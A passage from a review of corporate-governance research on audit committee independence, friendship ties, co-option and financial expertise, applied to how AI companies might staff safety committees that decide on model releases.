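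Openness helped in the share experiment, where outsiders would learn what the board said about a particular decision. It hurt in the friendship experiment, where they learned only that a relationship existed. Directors may behave better when they have to defend a decision, but worse when they have only disclosed a conflict of interest. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of openness directly, but it fits another result Malik describes. Gaynor and colleagues found that audit committee members were less likely to let the outside auditor sell the company other services when the company would have to disclose the arrangement.

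### How far the results carry over

Because these experiments used random assignment, they show that pay and friendship can change a person's judgment of the same facts, but they don't show how a real committee would act a week before a launch. The directors answered alone, on a computer, with nothing at stake, and had no colleagues to persuade them or chief executive to face afterward. They also read both sides of the case in a few paragraphs, whereas a real committee may never hear from the head of internal audit.

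Some of these omissions probably make the measured effects too small. William Black, a former bank regulator, points out that telling people to imagine a friendship is much weaker than a real friendship backed by mutual self-interest, and that the experiment leaves out the chief executive's ability to pick deferential directors. Other omissions could make the effects too large, because a real director who approves a bad figure may face a lawsuit, and colleagues without shares may change a conflicted member's mind.

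The research base is also small, and some of it has been retracted. Jacob Rose worked on the share, friendship and nonprofit experiments, and independent teams would need to repeat them before anyone relied on the exact numbers. Rose had also written several papers on directors with James Hunton, an accounting professor whom Bentley University found to have committed research misconduct. Retraction Watch reports that two of them were retracted, including a 2008 paper which claimed that directors with seats on several boards were less willing to support restatements. Malik's review relies on that paper, and the share experiment cites both as background. A third retracted paper concerned how audit committee members respond to anonymous whistleblowers. Hunton had supplied the data for all three, and Rose asked the journals to withdraw every joint paper for which Hunton had collected the data,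 according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). Hunton is not an author of the share or friendship experiments.

### Predictions for a safety committee

Suppose a company's head of safety testing wants to delay a model because of a borderline result, and the chief executive wants to launch it. The experiments predict that committee members who own shares they can soon sell will side with the chief executive more often than members paid in cash, if nobody outside will learn how they argued. If outsiders will see a record of the discussion, the difference should shrink or disappear. In the earlier release example, shares would have the same effect as the fear of losing a seat.

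Shares that members can't sell for many years should make them more cautious, but only about harms that would eventually lower the share price. In the student experiment, members favoured the group of shareholders they had a stake in at the expense of the other group. However long members must hold their shares, the shares don't give them a stake in the safety of people who own none. Paying members in cash would at least avoid giving them a stake in the launch.

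Committee members who are friends of the chief executive will probably accept more risk than other members, especially when the chief executive has a personal stake in the launch, such as a bonus or a funding round that depends on it. Disclosing the friendship on the company's website will probably not fix this and may make it worse. Both effects are likely to be strongest when test results are borderline. Directors in the share experiment could favour the managers because the disputed sum was too small for the outside auditor to force the issue. A safety committee has the same freedom when a test result falls near a threshold and no outside examiner can insist on a delay.

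## Company records: does independence matter?

Experiments show that a friendship or a shareholding can change how a director judges a written case. Researchers use filings from hundreds of real companies to test whether those with more independent audit committees publish more accurate accounts. They classify committee members by their ties to management and compare the companies' accounts. The results depend heavily on how they measure the quality of the accounts and define independence.

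### A majority of outsiders

The best-known study of this kind is Klein's *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002). Klein's earlier working paper of the same title (2000) uses 687 annual records from the early 1990s, all from companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Many companies therefore appear twice, and a second year from the same company adds less information than a year from a new company would.

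Klein used the companies' proxy statements (documents sent to shareholders before annual meetings) to sort directors into employees, outsiders and grey directors, who included former employees, relatives of the chief executive and people who did significant business with the company. About 80% of audit committee members were outsiders, 19% were grey and just over 1% were employees, so the study mostly compares outsiders with grey directors. The NYSE already required its companies to have audit committees made up entirely of directors independent of management, but it had not defined independence. Only 43% of the committees in the sample were fully independent by Klein's definition.

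Klein estimated normal accruals by applying the Jones model separately to each year and each industry with at least eight companies. On average, an extra dollar of sales added 3 cents of accruals, and a dollar of plant and equipment subtracted 8 cents. Klein then compared the size of abnormal accruals, ignoring whether they raised or lowered profit, across companies with different boards. The comparison adjusted for company size, debt, recent losses, market value relative to assets, and changes in profit.

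The table converts the working paper's estimates into percentages. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Feature of the board | Share of records with it | Difference in abnormal accruals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of audit committee independent | 87% | −32% | −51% to −6% |
| Entire audit committee independent | 43% | +4% | −19% to +33% |
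| Majority of full board independent | 74% | −14% | −34% to +12% |
| Outside owner of at least 5% of the shares on audit committee | 1.7% | −61% | −83% to −10% |
| Chief executive on pay committee, or no pay committee | 9% | +52% | 0% to +132% |

The median company had assets of about $3.1 billion, and the median abnormal accrual was 4% of assets, or about $126 million for a company of that size. A 32% reduction would lower that to about $85 million.

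The finding about majorities is uncertain. When Klein moved the cutoff from 50% to 40% or 60%, in a simpler comparison without the adjustments, the difference was no longer statistically significant. All three cutoffs classify a three-member committee the same way, so the result depends on larger committees that were nearly evenly split, and it may be partly due to chance. Klein's conclusion that a majority is the critical threshold is still plausible, because a majority can outvote everyone else. The finding about full independence is also uncertain. Its range includes a reduction of almost a fifth, so Klein's failure to find a benefit doesn't show there is none.

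The large estimate for outside shareholders comes from about a dozen company records. It shrank when Klein included people with smaller stakes, and was no longer statistically significant when those with a 2% stake were counted. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to safety committees, because large shareholders may gain from an early launch.

The published version is more favourable to independence. In it, Klein reports that companies with more independent committees had smaller abnormal accruals, as did those with more independent boards, whereas the working paper had found no clear link for boards after the adjustments. Klein also reports large increases in abnormal accruals at companies whose boards or committees became less independent. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because a company's fixed characteristics can't explain the change. It still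 doesn't show that losing independence caused the increases, since a chief executive who plans to manipulate the accounts may remove outside directors first. The effects were again largest at companies where outsiders were a minority.

### Fraud, restatements and auditors' warnings

Other researchers avoid accrual models by studying companies whose accounts were clearly wrong. Beasley (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition...*, compared 75 companies that had committed fraud with 75 matched companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a higher percentage of outside directors on their boards, both grey and fully independent. Having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

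The Treadway Commission, an inquiry into fraudulent reporting, found in 1987 that 69% of the public companies in the SEC's fraud cases from 1981 to 1986 had audit committees. That figure means little unless we know how common the committees were among honest companies. Studies that make this comparison disagree, although Klein cites one that found fewer overstated profits at companies with audit committees and another that found fewer SEC enforcement actions against them. Who sits on the committee may matter more than whether a company has one. Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), in *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, studied US frauds from 1978 to 2001 and found less fraud where more independent directors sat on the board and its audit committee.

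Evidence from restatements is also mixed. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, matched 88 companies that had restated their accounts between 1991 and 1999 with similar companies that had not. Restatements were less common where the audit committee was independent and where it met often. The researchers found much the same when they compared 44 fraudulent companies with 44 others. But Lin, Li and Yang (2006), in *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality*, examined accounts for 2000 and found that restatements were associated only with the committee's size, and were less common where it was larger. Agrawal and Chadha also found no link between independence and restatements.

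Full independence has more support in studies of how companies treat their auditors. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year must say so in the audit report. Managers may try to replace an auditor who gives this warning, called a going-concern opinion, because it can drive away lenders and customers. Klein cites a study by Carcello and Neal of 217 financially distressed manufacturers, in which auditors were less likely to give the warning when more of the audit committee were employees or grey directors. *Are fully independent audit committees really necessary?* (Bronson, Carcello and colleagues, 2009) examined going-concern reports and auditor dismissals, and found that the benefits of independence appeared consistently only when every committee member was independent.

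The two studies measure different things, so this result may not contradict Klein's. Abnormal accruals combine hundreds of small estimates, most of which no committee member ever sees. A going-concern opinion is one disputed judgment that managers badly want to avoid, and the committee can protect the auditor who makes it. One member sympathetic to management might matter more in that kind of dispute, perhaps by warning the chief executive what the others are thinking. Delaying a model release is also a single high-stakes judgment, so Bronson and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a safety committee.

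### Why the studies disagree

Pomeroy and Thornton (2008), in *Meta-analysis and the Accounting Literature*, tried to combine the studies of audit committee independence into one estimate. They concluded that they couldn't do so reliably, because researchers defined financial reporting quality too inconsistently and rarely replicated one another's work. The choice of measure explained about half of the variation in results.

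Pomeroy and Thornton found that independent committees seemed better at improving the audit than at improving the accounts themselves. They also point out that a committee that finds errors can raise abnormal accruals as well as restatements, because the corrections show up in both. Judging a safety committee by its company's reported incidents would create a similar problem.

Researchers disagree about which outcomes are good. Pomeroy and Thornton cite averting a going-concern opinion as an example of what an effective committee does, presumably because the committee made the company deal with its problems in time. Other researchers treat a shortage of these opinions as a sign that the committee gave in to managers. Either could be true of a particular company. Launch delays are just as ambiguous, since a safety committee that never delays a model may be weak or may have made managers more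 careful.

Later reviews are more positive. *Audit quality, corporate governance, and earnings management* (Lin and Hwang, 2010) combined 48 studies and found less earnings management where audit committees were more independent. *The link between audit committees, corporate governance quality and firm performance* (Velte, 2017) reviewed 117 studies of audit committees and found that a comparatively high number linked independence to better earnings. But Velte's method counts statistically significant results, so it gives small effects the same weight as large ones. Pomeroy and Thornton also found signs of publication bias, meaning that journals and researchers favour striking results over null ones. Reviews of published papers have this bias however many papers they cover, so the consensus that Ghafran and O'Sullivan describe is probably too optimistic.

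Some of the disagreement may arise because the grey category combines very different people. *Are all Audit Committee Financial Experts Created Equally?*, by Felo and Solieri, separates them. Financial analysts rated companies' disclosures higher when more of the committee were financial experts from firms that provided services to the company, and lower when more were experts related to its executives. A business tie may bring knowledge of the company that partly makes up for the conflict of interest, while a family tie brings loyalty to the executives. Felo and Solieri question whether the rules should exclude every grey director. A safety committee faces the same trade-off if it wants a member from a firm that tests the company's models.

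The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required every listed company to have a fully independent audit committee. This removed most of the variation that these studies relied on, so formal independence could no longer explain why some companies' accounts were better than others. *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees, and Earnings Management* (2010) compares years before and after the Act and reports that earnings management did not vary with the composition of the audit committee. It also reports no evidence that earnings management declined overall after the Act. The committee's size, activity and length of service had some association with earnings management, but this was considerably weaker after the Act.

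### Friends who pass every test

Once formal independence was almost universal, researchers began to look for ties that the rules don't cover. In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) used BoardEx, a commercial database of business leaders' careers and memberships, to find links between chief executives and audit committee members at US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014), the sample covered about 2,000 companies. Almost 40% had a committee with social ties to the chief executive, and on those committees an average of nearly half the members had such a tie.

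The researchers distinguished ties from work (such as serving together on another company's board), ties from the same university, and friendship ties from clubs, charities and leisure. Only friendship ties, such as belonging to the same golf club, had a significant effect by themselves. CPA Practice Advisor reports that companies with these ties had larger abnormal accruals and paid their auditors less, which suggests that the auditors did less work. The auditors also gave fewer going-concern opinions, and were less likely to report material weaknesses or reported them late.

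Sharing a golf club is a crude measure of friendship, because members may barely know each other and close friends may belong to different clubs. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Companies with friendly committees reported fewer material weaknesses, but they also had larger abnormal accruals and less auditing. This makes it more likely that some weaknesses went unreported than that these companies had better controls.

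The null result for old colleagues and classmates suggests that not every personal tie weakens a committee. Bruynseels and Cardinaels describe these ties as "advice networks". In the Adams and Ferreira model, a chief executive tells friendlier directors more, so some familiarity could improve members' information enough to offset any loss of toughness. The Bruynseels and Cardinaels study can't show whether this happened. But formal rules concentrate on jobs and payments, and don't cover the ties that mattered in the study.

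Some companies may have replaced business or family ties with social ones. In *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, Kim (2009) found more earnings management where audit committee members had social ties to the chief executive. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, some companies had to replace members whose business or family ties broke the new rules. Those that chose replacements with social ties to the chief executive managed earnings more than those that didn't. Kim concludes that social ties became an unregulated way for chief executives to capture financial reporting. But the evidence on social ties is thin, and Velte's review lists the topic among those that need much more research.

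### Members who joined under the current chief executive

Chief executives often help to choose new directors, and a director may be reluctant to oppose the person who brought them in, even if the two aren't friends. Researchers therefore calculate co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. If a chief executive started in 2020 and three of the four members of the audit committee joined the board later, the committee's co-option is 75%, even if all four members pass every test of formal independence.

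*Co-opted Boards* (2014) introduced this measure for whole boards. Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. They were also paid more, but their pay was not more closely tied to performance. The share of directors who were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive arrived explained the strength of monitoring better than the usual measure of independence.

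Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, expected committees with more co-opted members, meaning those who joined after the chief executive, to monitor less effectively. They found that companies with such committees had more misstatements and larger abnormal accruals. *Director Connectedness* (2018) found that well-connected audit committee members were associated with better financial reporting if they were independent and had joined before the chief executive. Connections had no significant effect among co-opted members.

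An obvious weakness of the measure is that co-option rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and those who last are often successful and hard to replace. In the Hermalin and Weisbach model, such chief executives can bargain for a weaker board, so co-option may partly measure their power. The measure also counts all newcomers the same way, even if an angry shareholder pushed for one of them. A new chief executive's board counts as entirely free of co-option, even if the directors are eager to defend the person they have just hired.

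In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness in Substance Versus in Form*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) found that financial experts on the audit committee were associated with fewer material weaknesses in internal control, but that this association weakened as the chief executive's power increased and eventually disappeared. If the same is true of AI companies, adding a respected scientist to the safety committee will achieve little under a dominant founder.

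Klein's working paper finds a weaker link between chief executives' power and earnings management. Abnormal accruals were about 50% larger at companies where the chief executive sat on the committee that sets executives' pay, or that had no such committee. That difference was no longer significant once Klein controlled for the chief executive's shareholding. Companies whose chief executives owned more shares had larger abnormal accruals, so the motive to raise the share price may explain part of the apparent effect of power.

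### Do honest companies choose independent committees?

All these studies face the objection that companies choose their own directors. Suppose that audit committees have no effect whatever. There are 100 well-run companies, of which 5% restate their accounts, and 100 badly run companies, of which 15% do. Eighty of the well-run companies choose independent committees, but only 40 of the badly run ones do. Then:

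- Of the 120 companies with independent committees, 10 restate (4 well run and 6 badly run), or 8.3%.
- Of the 80 other companies, 10 restate (1 well run and 9 badly run), or 12.5%.

If honest chief executives are more likely to appoint independent committees, restatements could be a third less common at companies with such committees even if the committees did nothing. That is about the size of the difference in abnormal accruals that Klein found for majority-independent committees. Researchers adjust for company size, debt and past losses, but they can't adjust for a chief executive's honesty because no database records it. Selection can also make independence look useless or harmful, because a company that has just had a scandal may appoint independent directors to reassure investors.

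Rules that force companies to change their committees offer a way around this problem. Klein later helped to study 1,122 companies after the exchanges started requiring full independence in 1999, and found no measurable benefit, according to NYU Stern's *Is the Three-Person Independent Audit Committee Requirement Superfluous?*

Accrual measures add their own errors. In Klein's sample, no company's total accruals exceeded 41% of its assets, yet the largest estimate of abnormal accruals was 563% of assets. The model must have estimated that company's normal accruals at more than five times its assets in magnitude. In a quarter of the industry estimates, higher sales did not go with higher accruals, contrary to the model's assumption. Klein notes that any test for earnings management also tests the accrual model.

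If the errors are random, they make real effects harder to detect, so a null result is only weak evidence that independence doesn't matter. Errors that vary with the type of company are worse because they can create false effects. For example, if the statistical model fits fast-growing companies badly, and those companies also have more grey directors, independence will appear to improve the accounts even if it doesn't.

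The finding that holds up best against these objections is that personal loyalty to the chief executive weakens oversight. Bruynseels and Cardinaels's result could mean that friendship makes members lenient, or that chief executives who want lenient members recruit their friends. But recruitment can't explain the results of the friendship experiment, which used random assignment. The company records and the experiment have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. The results on co-option are also consistent with it, though no study has randomly assigned whether directors join a board before or after its chief executive.

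The evidence against committees dominated by insiders and grey directors is reasonably good, since Klein's published results, Uzun and colleagues' fraud study and Abbott and colleagues' restatement study broadly agree. Research has not settled whether a fully independent committee is better than one with an independent majority, although the studies of auditors' warnings support full independence where managers strongly oppose a particular decision. Little evidence suggests that a company becomes safer just by creating a committee whose members meet a written rule.

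An outsider assessing an AI company can treat a safety committee filled with the chief executive's friends as a warning sign without knowing whether friendship makes the members lenient or the chief executive chose them because they already were. The cause matters more to someone writing a rule. A ban on friends would help if friendship itself makes members lenient, but a chief executive who wants a lenient committee could look for lenient strangers instead.

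## Company records: does expertise matter?

Committee members who are independent of the chief executive may still miss a bad estimate because they don't understand it. Studies of company records provide stronger support for putting financial experts on audit committees than for formal independence, though their findings differ on which experts help.

### Companies that restated and companies that did not

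In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2003; final version 2005), Agrawal and Chadha studied 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001, excluding technical restatements such as those that follow a merger or a change in accounting rules. They paired each company with one of similar market value in the same industry that had not restated in the previous two years. Most of the 159 restatements were serious: 130 lowered reported profit, and share prices fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement.

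They defined financial experts narrowly, as independent directors who were certified accountants or financial analysts, or who had worked in corporate finance, for example as chief financial officers.

| | Restating companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors, average share of board | 69% | 68% |
| Independent members, average share of audit committee | 94% | 94% |
| Chief executive chairs the board | 64% | 62% |
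| Chief executive on nominating committee, or no such committee | 80% | 82% |
| Non-audit work, average share of auditor's fees | 49% | 50% |
| Independent financial expert on the board | 18% | 44% |
| Independent financial expert on the audit committee | 15% | 33% |

Only the last two differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The company's own finance chief also sat on the audit committee more often at the matched companies (10%, against 2%), which might mean an insider is a useful source of information. But that difference was no longer significant once Agrawal and Chadha adjusted for the committee's other features.

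They report that an expert on the audit committee lowers the probability of a restatement by 0.22. This figure applies to a pair of otherwise similar companies, one of which has restated, and not to companies in an ordinary year, when few restate. With no other information, each company in the pair has a 50% chance of being the one that restated. If only one of them has an expert on its audit committee, that company's chance falls to 28%. Because restatements are rare, this is equivalent to companies with an expert restating about 60% less often than companies without one.

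The contrast between expertise and independence is less clear than it appears in the table. Independence varied much less than expertise, because most companies in both groups already had fully independent audit committees. The study therefore had little chance of detecting an effect of independence.

Well-run companies may simply be more likely to recruit accountants. Agrawal and Chadha found almost no correlation between having an expert and profitability over the previous three years, but profitability is an imperfect sign of a well-run company because a profitable company can have dishonest managers. Experts might also help managers hide problems, which would reduce restatements too. Agrawal and Chadha consider this unlikely, since an independent director has little to gain from a cover-up and could be sued for it.

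Other early studies had similar results. Bédard, Chtourou and Courteau (2004) compared US companies with high and low abnormal accruals in 1996. They found less aggressive earnings management where committee members had financial expertise or experience on other boards, and where the committee had a clear written mandate. The results were similar whether managers had pushed profit up or down. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) cites two studies, covering 44 and 87 companies, that also linked fraud to a lack of financial experts. Velte found many later studies with favourable results. One exception is Livne's British study, *Audit Committee Competencies and Audit Effort*, which found little evidence that members' expertise affected how much work the outside auditor did.

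### Who counts as an expert

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the exact definition of a financial expert to the SEC. The SEC's first proposal, in October 2002, was limited to the accounting and finance jobs listed in the Act. Companies objected that people who met this definition would be hard to recruit and might take seats from directors who better suited the board's overall needs.

The final rule, adopted in January 2003, was much broader. It also accepts people who have analysed or evaluated financial statements, such as investment bankers, and people who have actively supervised those who prepare them. Experts must still understand accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, but a chief executive who has supervised a finance chief can qualify without having prepared accounts.

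According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), the share of S&P 500 boards that named at least one expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004. The disclosure rule had only just taken effect, so part of this increase probably came from companies relabelling existing directors as experts. Still, nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

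In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006) tested whether the broader definition let in people who didn't help. They looked at 283 companies in 2003, the first year of the rule, and read the biographies of any experts the companies had named. At 141 companies, at least one expert had worked in accounting or corporate finance. At 85, all the experts had other backgrounds, and 57 companies named no expert. More than 80% of the experts without accounting experience were current or former senior executives.

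Companies with an accounting expert on the audit committee had smaller abnormal accruals than companies with no expert, but companies whose only experts were executives did not. Carcello and colleagues suggest that executives may be too busy with their own companies, or may think managers should have some freedom in setting these figures. The second explanation fits the Canadian experiment, in which committee members who also held senior management jobs sided with managers more often.

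Bankers, lawyers and other experts who were neither accountants nor executives also seemed to help, but that result comes from only 13 companies. The link between accounting experts and smaller abnormal accruals was stronger when the experts were independent of the company.

Adding an accounting expert helped at companies with weak governance but made no measurable difference at those with strong governance. Carcello and colleagues measured governance by six features, such as the independence of the board and the share of stock held by institutions. They conclude that experts and other safeguards can substitute for each other.

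The study also tested whether managers who can't adjust the accounts cut spending on research or advertising instead. It reports higher "abnormal discretionary expenditures" at weakly governed companies with an accounting expert, and presents this as evidence of such cuts. But it defines the measure as actual spending minus normal spending, so a higher figure should mean more spending. The study therefore doesn't settle whether managers made these cuts.

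Using more recent data, Szerwo found in *Audit Committee Expertise*, a University of Washington thesis, that accounting experts, even former audit partners, did no better than other financial experts after companies had adjusted to the Act. Szerwo compared one kind of expert with another, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless. By then, companies had better controls and committees knew more about finance, so another accountant may have added little. Today's safety committees are probably more like the audit committees of 2000, most of which had no expert at all, so the older studies may be the better guide.

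### How investors react to an appointment

If investors think an expert will make a company's accounts more reliable, its share price should rise when it appoints one. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured three-day share price changes when 702 new outside directors joined audit committees before the Act took effect. As Carcello and colleagues summarise it, prices rose on average when the new member had accounting experience. Prices did not react significantly when the new member was a financial expert without accounting experience, which the researchers defined as someone who had run a business. Davidson, Xie and Xu (2004), in *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, also found that prices rose when new members had financial expertise. They used 136 announcements, mostly by small Nasdaq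 companies.

This method avoids one problem with comparing companies, since investors already knew each company's permanent strengths before the announcement. But it measures investors' expectations, which could have been wrong. Investors may also have been reacting to what the appointment revealed about the managers, because managers who plan to falsify the accounts are unlikely to invite an accountant to check them.

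The price rise was larger at companies that already had strong governance. DeFond and colleagues conclude that expertise helps only when both the expert and the company have the characteristics needed to use it. This conflicts with the finding that experts matter only where governance is weak. A University of Oregon thesis, *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, supports DeFond and colleagues. It found no overall improvement in reporting quality after companies appointed an accounting expert, but strongly governed companies improved more than weakly governed ones.

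The thesis has the advantage of following companies over time, whereas Carcello and colleagues compared different companies in a single year. Strongly governed companies may also have had so little earnings management in 2003 that an expert could not reduce it much further. The evidence slightly favours the view that expertise works best alongside other strengths, as the release example in the theory section also implies.

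### Experts whom managers can ignore

An expert who finds a problem still has to get managers to fix it. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest audit firms, found many misstatements at the rubbish-collection company Waste Management but could not persuade the company to correct them. Badolato and colleagues use the case to argue that experts also need the standing to confront a chief executive.

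They tested this with 29,074 annual company records from 2001 to 2008. They measured status by seats on other listed companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. They compared committee members with the company's chief executive and finance chief, and classed a committee as having high relative status only if its advantage over them was above the median on all three measures. The main outcome was accounting irregularities, meaning enforcement cases that alleged intentional misconduct and settled shareholder lawsuits over the accounts. These affected 2.8% of the records.

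Financial expertise alone had no significant link with accounting irregularities, but expertise combined with high status was linked to fewer of them. Badolato and colleagues estimated the effect of high status as a drop of 0.5 percentage points in the rate of irregularities, or about 18% of the average rate. In a smaller sample of mostly larger companies, the drop was 1.3 points.

The paper's 0.5 figure is the sum of two estimates and applies only to committees made up entirely of experts. High status is associated with 2.1 points more irregularities when no member is an expert, and combining it with expertise subtracts 2.6 points when every member is an expert. If the effect changes steadily between these extremes, high status is associated with fewer irregularities only when more than about 80% of members are experts. Experts made up 49% of the average committee in 2001 and 60% in 2008,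 even under the SEC's broad definition. The study is therefore better evidence that experts need status than that prestigious committees are safer. Prestigious members who know little about accounting may even make managers bolder.

Several further tests support the idea that high-status experts deter misconduct. The combination of expertise and high status was associated with smaller abnormal accruals but not with honest accounting errors, which deterrence wouldn't affect. There was also no sign that high-status directors avoided companies where they suspected fraud, which could have produced the same pattern. When membership changed at companies with irregularities, the committee's relative status changed similarly before and after the misconduct began.

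The status of the committee as a whole made a detectable difference, but the chair's status alone did not, and neither did the status of independent directors outside the committee.

Accountants tended to lower the committee's status, and the result for irregularities came mainly from members with supervisory experience, such as former chief executives. Carcello and colleagues found no benefit from executives, but they studied abnormal accruals rather than irregularities. An accountant is more likely to notice the small judgments behind abnormal accruals. Managers who commit fraud break the rules deliberately, and they may fear a challenge from a former chief executive more than one from a retired auditor. Lisic and colleagues' finding that experts made less difference under powerful chief executives also suggests that stopping a problem takes different strengths from noticing it.

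### Knowledge of the industry and its technology

An accountant may understand the rules but not the business. For example, judging whether a drug company should write off its unsold stock requires some idea of how quickly the drugs expire and whether a rival product will soon replace them. Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise*, predicted that committee members who knew the industry would oversee accounts and auditors better. They looked at restatements, abnormal accruals and the fees companies paid their auditors, and reported results in line with the prediction.

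Technical knowledge seems to help too. *The impact of audit committee information technology expertise* (Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno, 2019) found that companies with an information technology expert on the audit committee were less likely to have material restatements. These companies also announced their earnings sooner and were less likely to report material weaknesses related to information technology. Such weaknesses made up 55% of all reported material weaknesses.

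This study is the closest match in the audit committee research to an AI expert on a safety committee. Companies that hire the kind of director it studied may already have better computer systems, but the results held when the researchers looked only at companies whose systems were good overall. The results were also largely the same when they followed companies over time. However, the study still measured accounting outcomes, which have established rules for what counts as an error.

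Boards have less experience with cybersecurity risk and fewer rules for handling it. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Among the larger ones, data breaches were less likely if the chief executive had worked in information technology or if directors also sat on technology companies' boards. Each helped more when the other was present. As with independence, selection can distort these findings, because a company that has just been hacked may recruit a technologist.

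For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, 11 cybersecurity executives and 7 consultants to find out how expertise affects boards' oversight of cybersecurity. Boards with and without experts did much the same things. They put security on the agenda, received reports and questioned the executive in charge. Most interviewees with expertise said that directors without it tended to ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or to ask whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some of these directors relied on the security executive to teach them about the risks and even how to oversee security, so the executives largely shaped the review of their own work.

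Directors without expertise were also worse at noticing when executives had filtered a report, and less likely to see filtering as a problem. Lowry and colleagues conclude that these directors' oversight was mostly symbolic, though the directors didn't know it. Earlier research had attributed symbolic oversight to powerful managers who resist scrutiny. Security executives are not especially powerful, so in this case the directors' lack of knowledge was enough to make their oversight symbolic.

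The interviews can't show how common the problem is, and experts have an interest in saying that boards need experts. But few boards seem to think they lack expertise. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 75% of about 160 directors agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert. Yet fewer than 15% of the 1,000 companies that Lowry and colleagues checked disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise.

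A 2026 Harvard Business Review article by people who have interviewed boards argues that recruiting more cybersecurity experts as directors is the wrong use of time and effort. It quotes a technologist on several boards who has trouble keeping up with AI and cybersecurity. A director who last tested an AI model three years ago may know little about current models, whereas accounting knowledge may stay useful for decades.

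Boards are now recruiting AI experts, with uncertain results. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance*, which covers 1,120 companies, found that the share of boards reporting an AI expert rose from 15% at the end of 2021 to 25% in June 2025. MSCI, which sells research to investors, judged that only 14% of boards had integrated the expertise effectively. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a report that found 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different companies and there is no official definition of AI expertise. Business Chief (2026) points out that a retired telecoms boss and a hands-on AI governance specialist can both count as having "technology experience".

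### What would count as expertise on AI safety

The closest match to accounting experience, as to audit knowledge in the experiments, is having designed or run model tests. Someone who has only managed testers is more like the chief executive who once supervised a finance chief. A member who has designed or run tests would know to ask how many attempts the testers made, who decided when to stop, and what result would have counted as a failure. If the findings of the early accounting studies apply to AI safety committees, this background is the most likely to help a committee notice that a reassuring report is weak.

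Security expertise on a safety committee is comparable to knowledge of a company's controls and computer systems on an audit committee. It would help members judge whether outsiders could steal a model or staff could switch off its safeguards. The study of information technology experts gives some reason to expect this expertise to help, but mainly with problems of this kind. A security specialist may not be able to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

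Risk managers from industries such as aviation or nuclear power would bring different knowledge, including how organisations come to ignore their own limits and how to set a threshold before seeing the results. No study of audit committees tests this background directly. The closest evidence is Bédard and colleagues' result for members with experience on other boards, so any prediction about risk managers is weaker.

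Former heads of technology companies would probably add more standing than ability to detect a bad test. The accounting studies suggest that a committee needs both, and that the expert's colleagues matter as much as the expert. In the earlier release example, a committee that acts on every warning flag loses 5.4 per model, and one that can't interpret the flags loses 10. Suppose only one member understands the flags and the others follow that member's advice half the time. The loss is then 7.7, the same as if managers had hidden half the flags from an all-expert committee. If the others give way whenever the chief executive objects, and the chief executive objects to every delay, the loss is 10, the same as if no member understood the flags.

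A lone expert could even do harm if the other members become complacent, a possibility Agrawal and Chadha mention. Suppose members without an expert could work out half the flags themselves, for a loss of 7.7. If they stop trying when an expert arrives, and then follow the expert's advice only 30% of the time, the loss rises to 8.6. Agrawal and Chadha found no sign of complacency on audit committees, but the accountants on those committees had an outside auditor to back them up.

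AI companies will probably face the same shortage of candidates that led the SEC to widen its definition. Many people who have tested frontier models have worked for one of the companies that build them, and may still own its shares or hope to work there again. A company can fill the seat more easily by loosening its definition of expertise or independence. Carcello and colleagues' results suggest that either choice would make the expert less useful, since the experts with the clearest benefit had done the work themselves and had no other ties to the company.

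## Rule changes: when adding outside directors helped and when it hurt

A new rule can partly get around the problem that companies choose their own directors, because it forces some of them to change their boards. Researchers who used the US rules of 2002 and 2003 in this way found that adding outside directors had little effect, on average, on profits or earnings management. But the average may hide opposite effects, with outsiders helping where information about the company was easy to get and doing harm where it was hard to get.

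### What a rule change can show

In *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, Atanasov and Black (2015) reviewed 863 studies of corporate governance published between 2001 and 2011. They judged that only a small minority had a convincing way to show cause and effect. Most of those relied on an outside event, usually a change in the law, that affected some companies and not others. Such an event helps rule out reverse causation, in which high profits lead a company to appoint outside directors.

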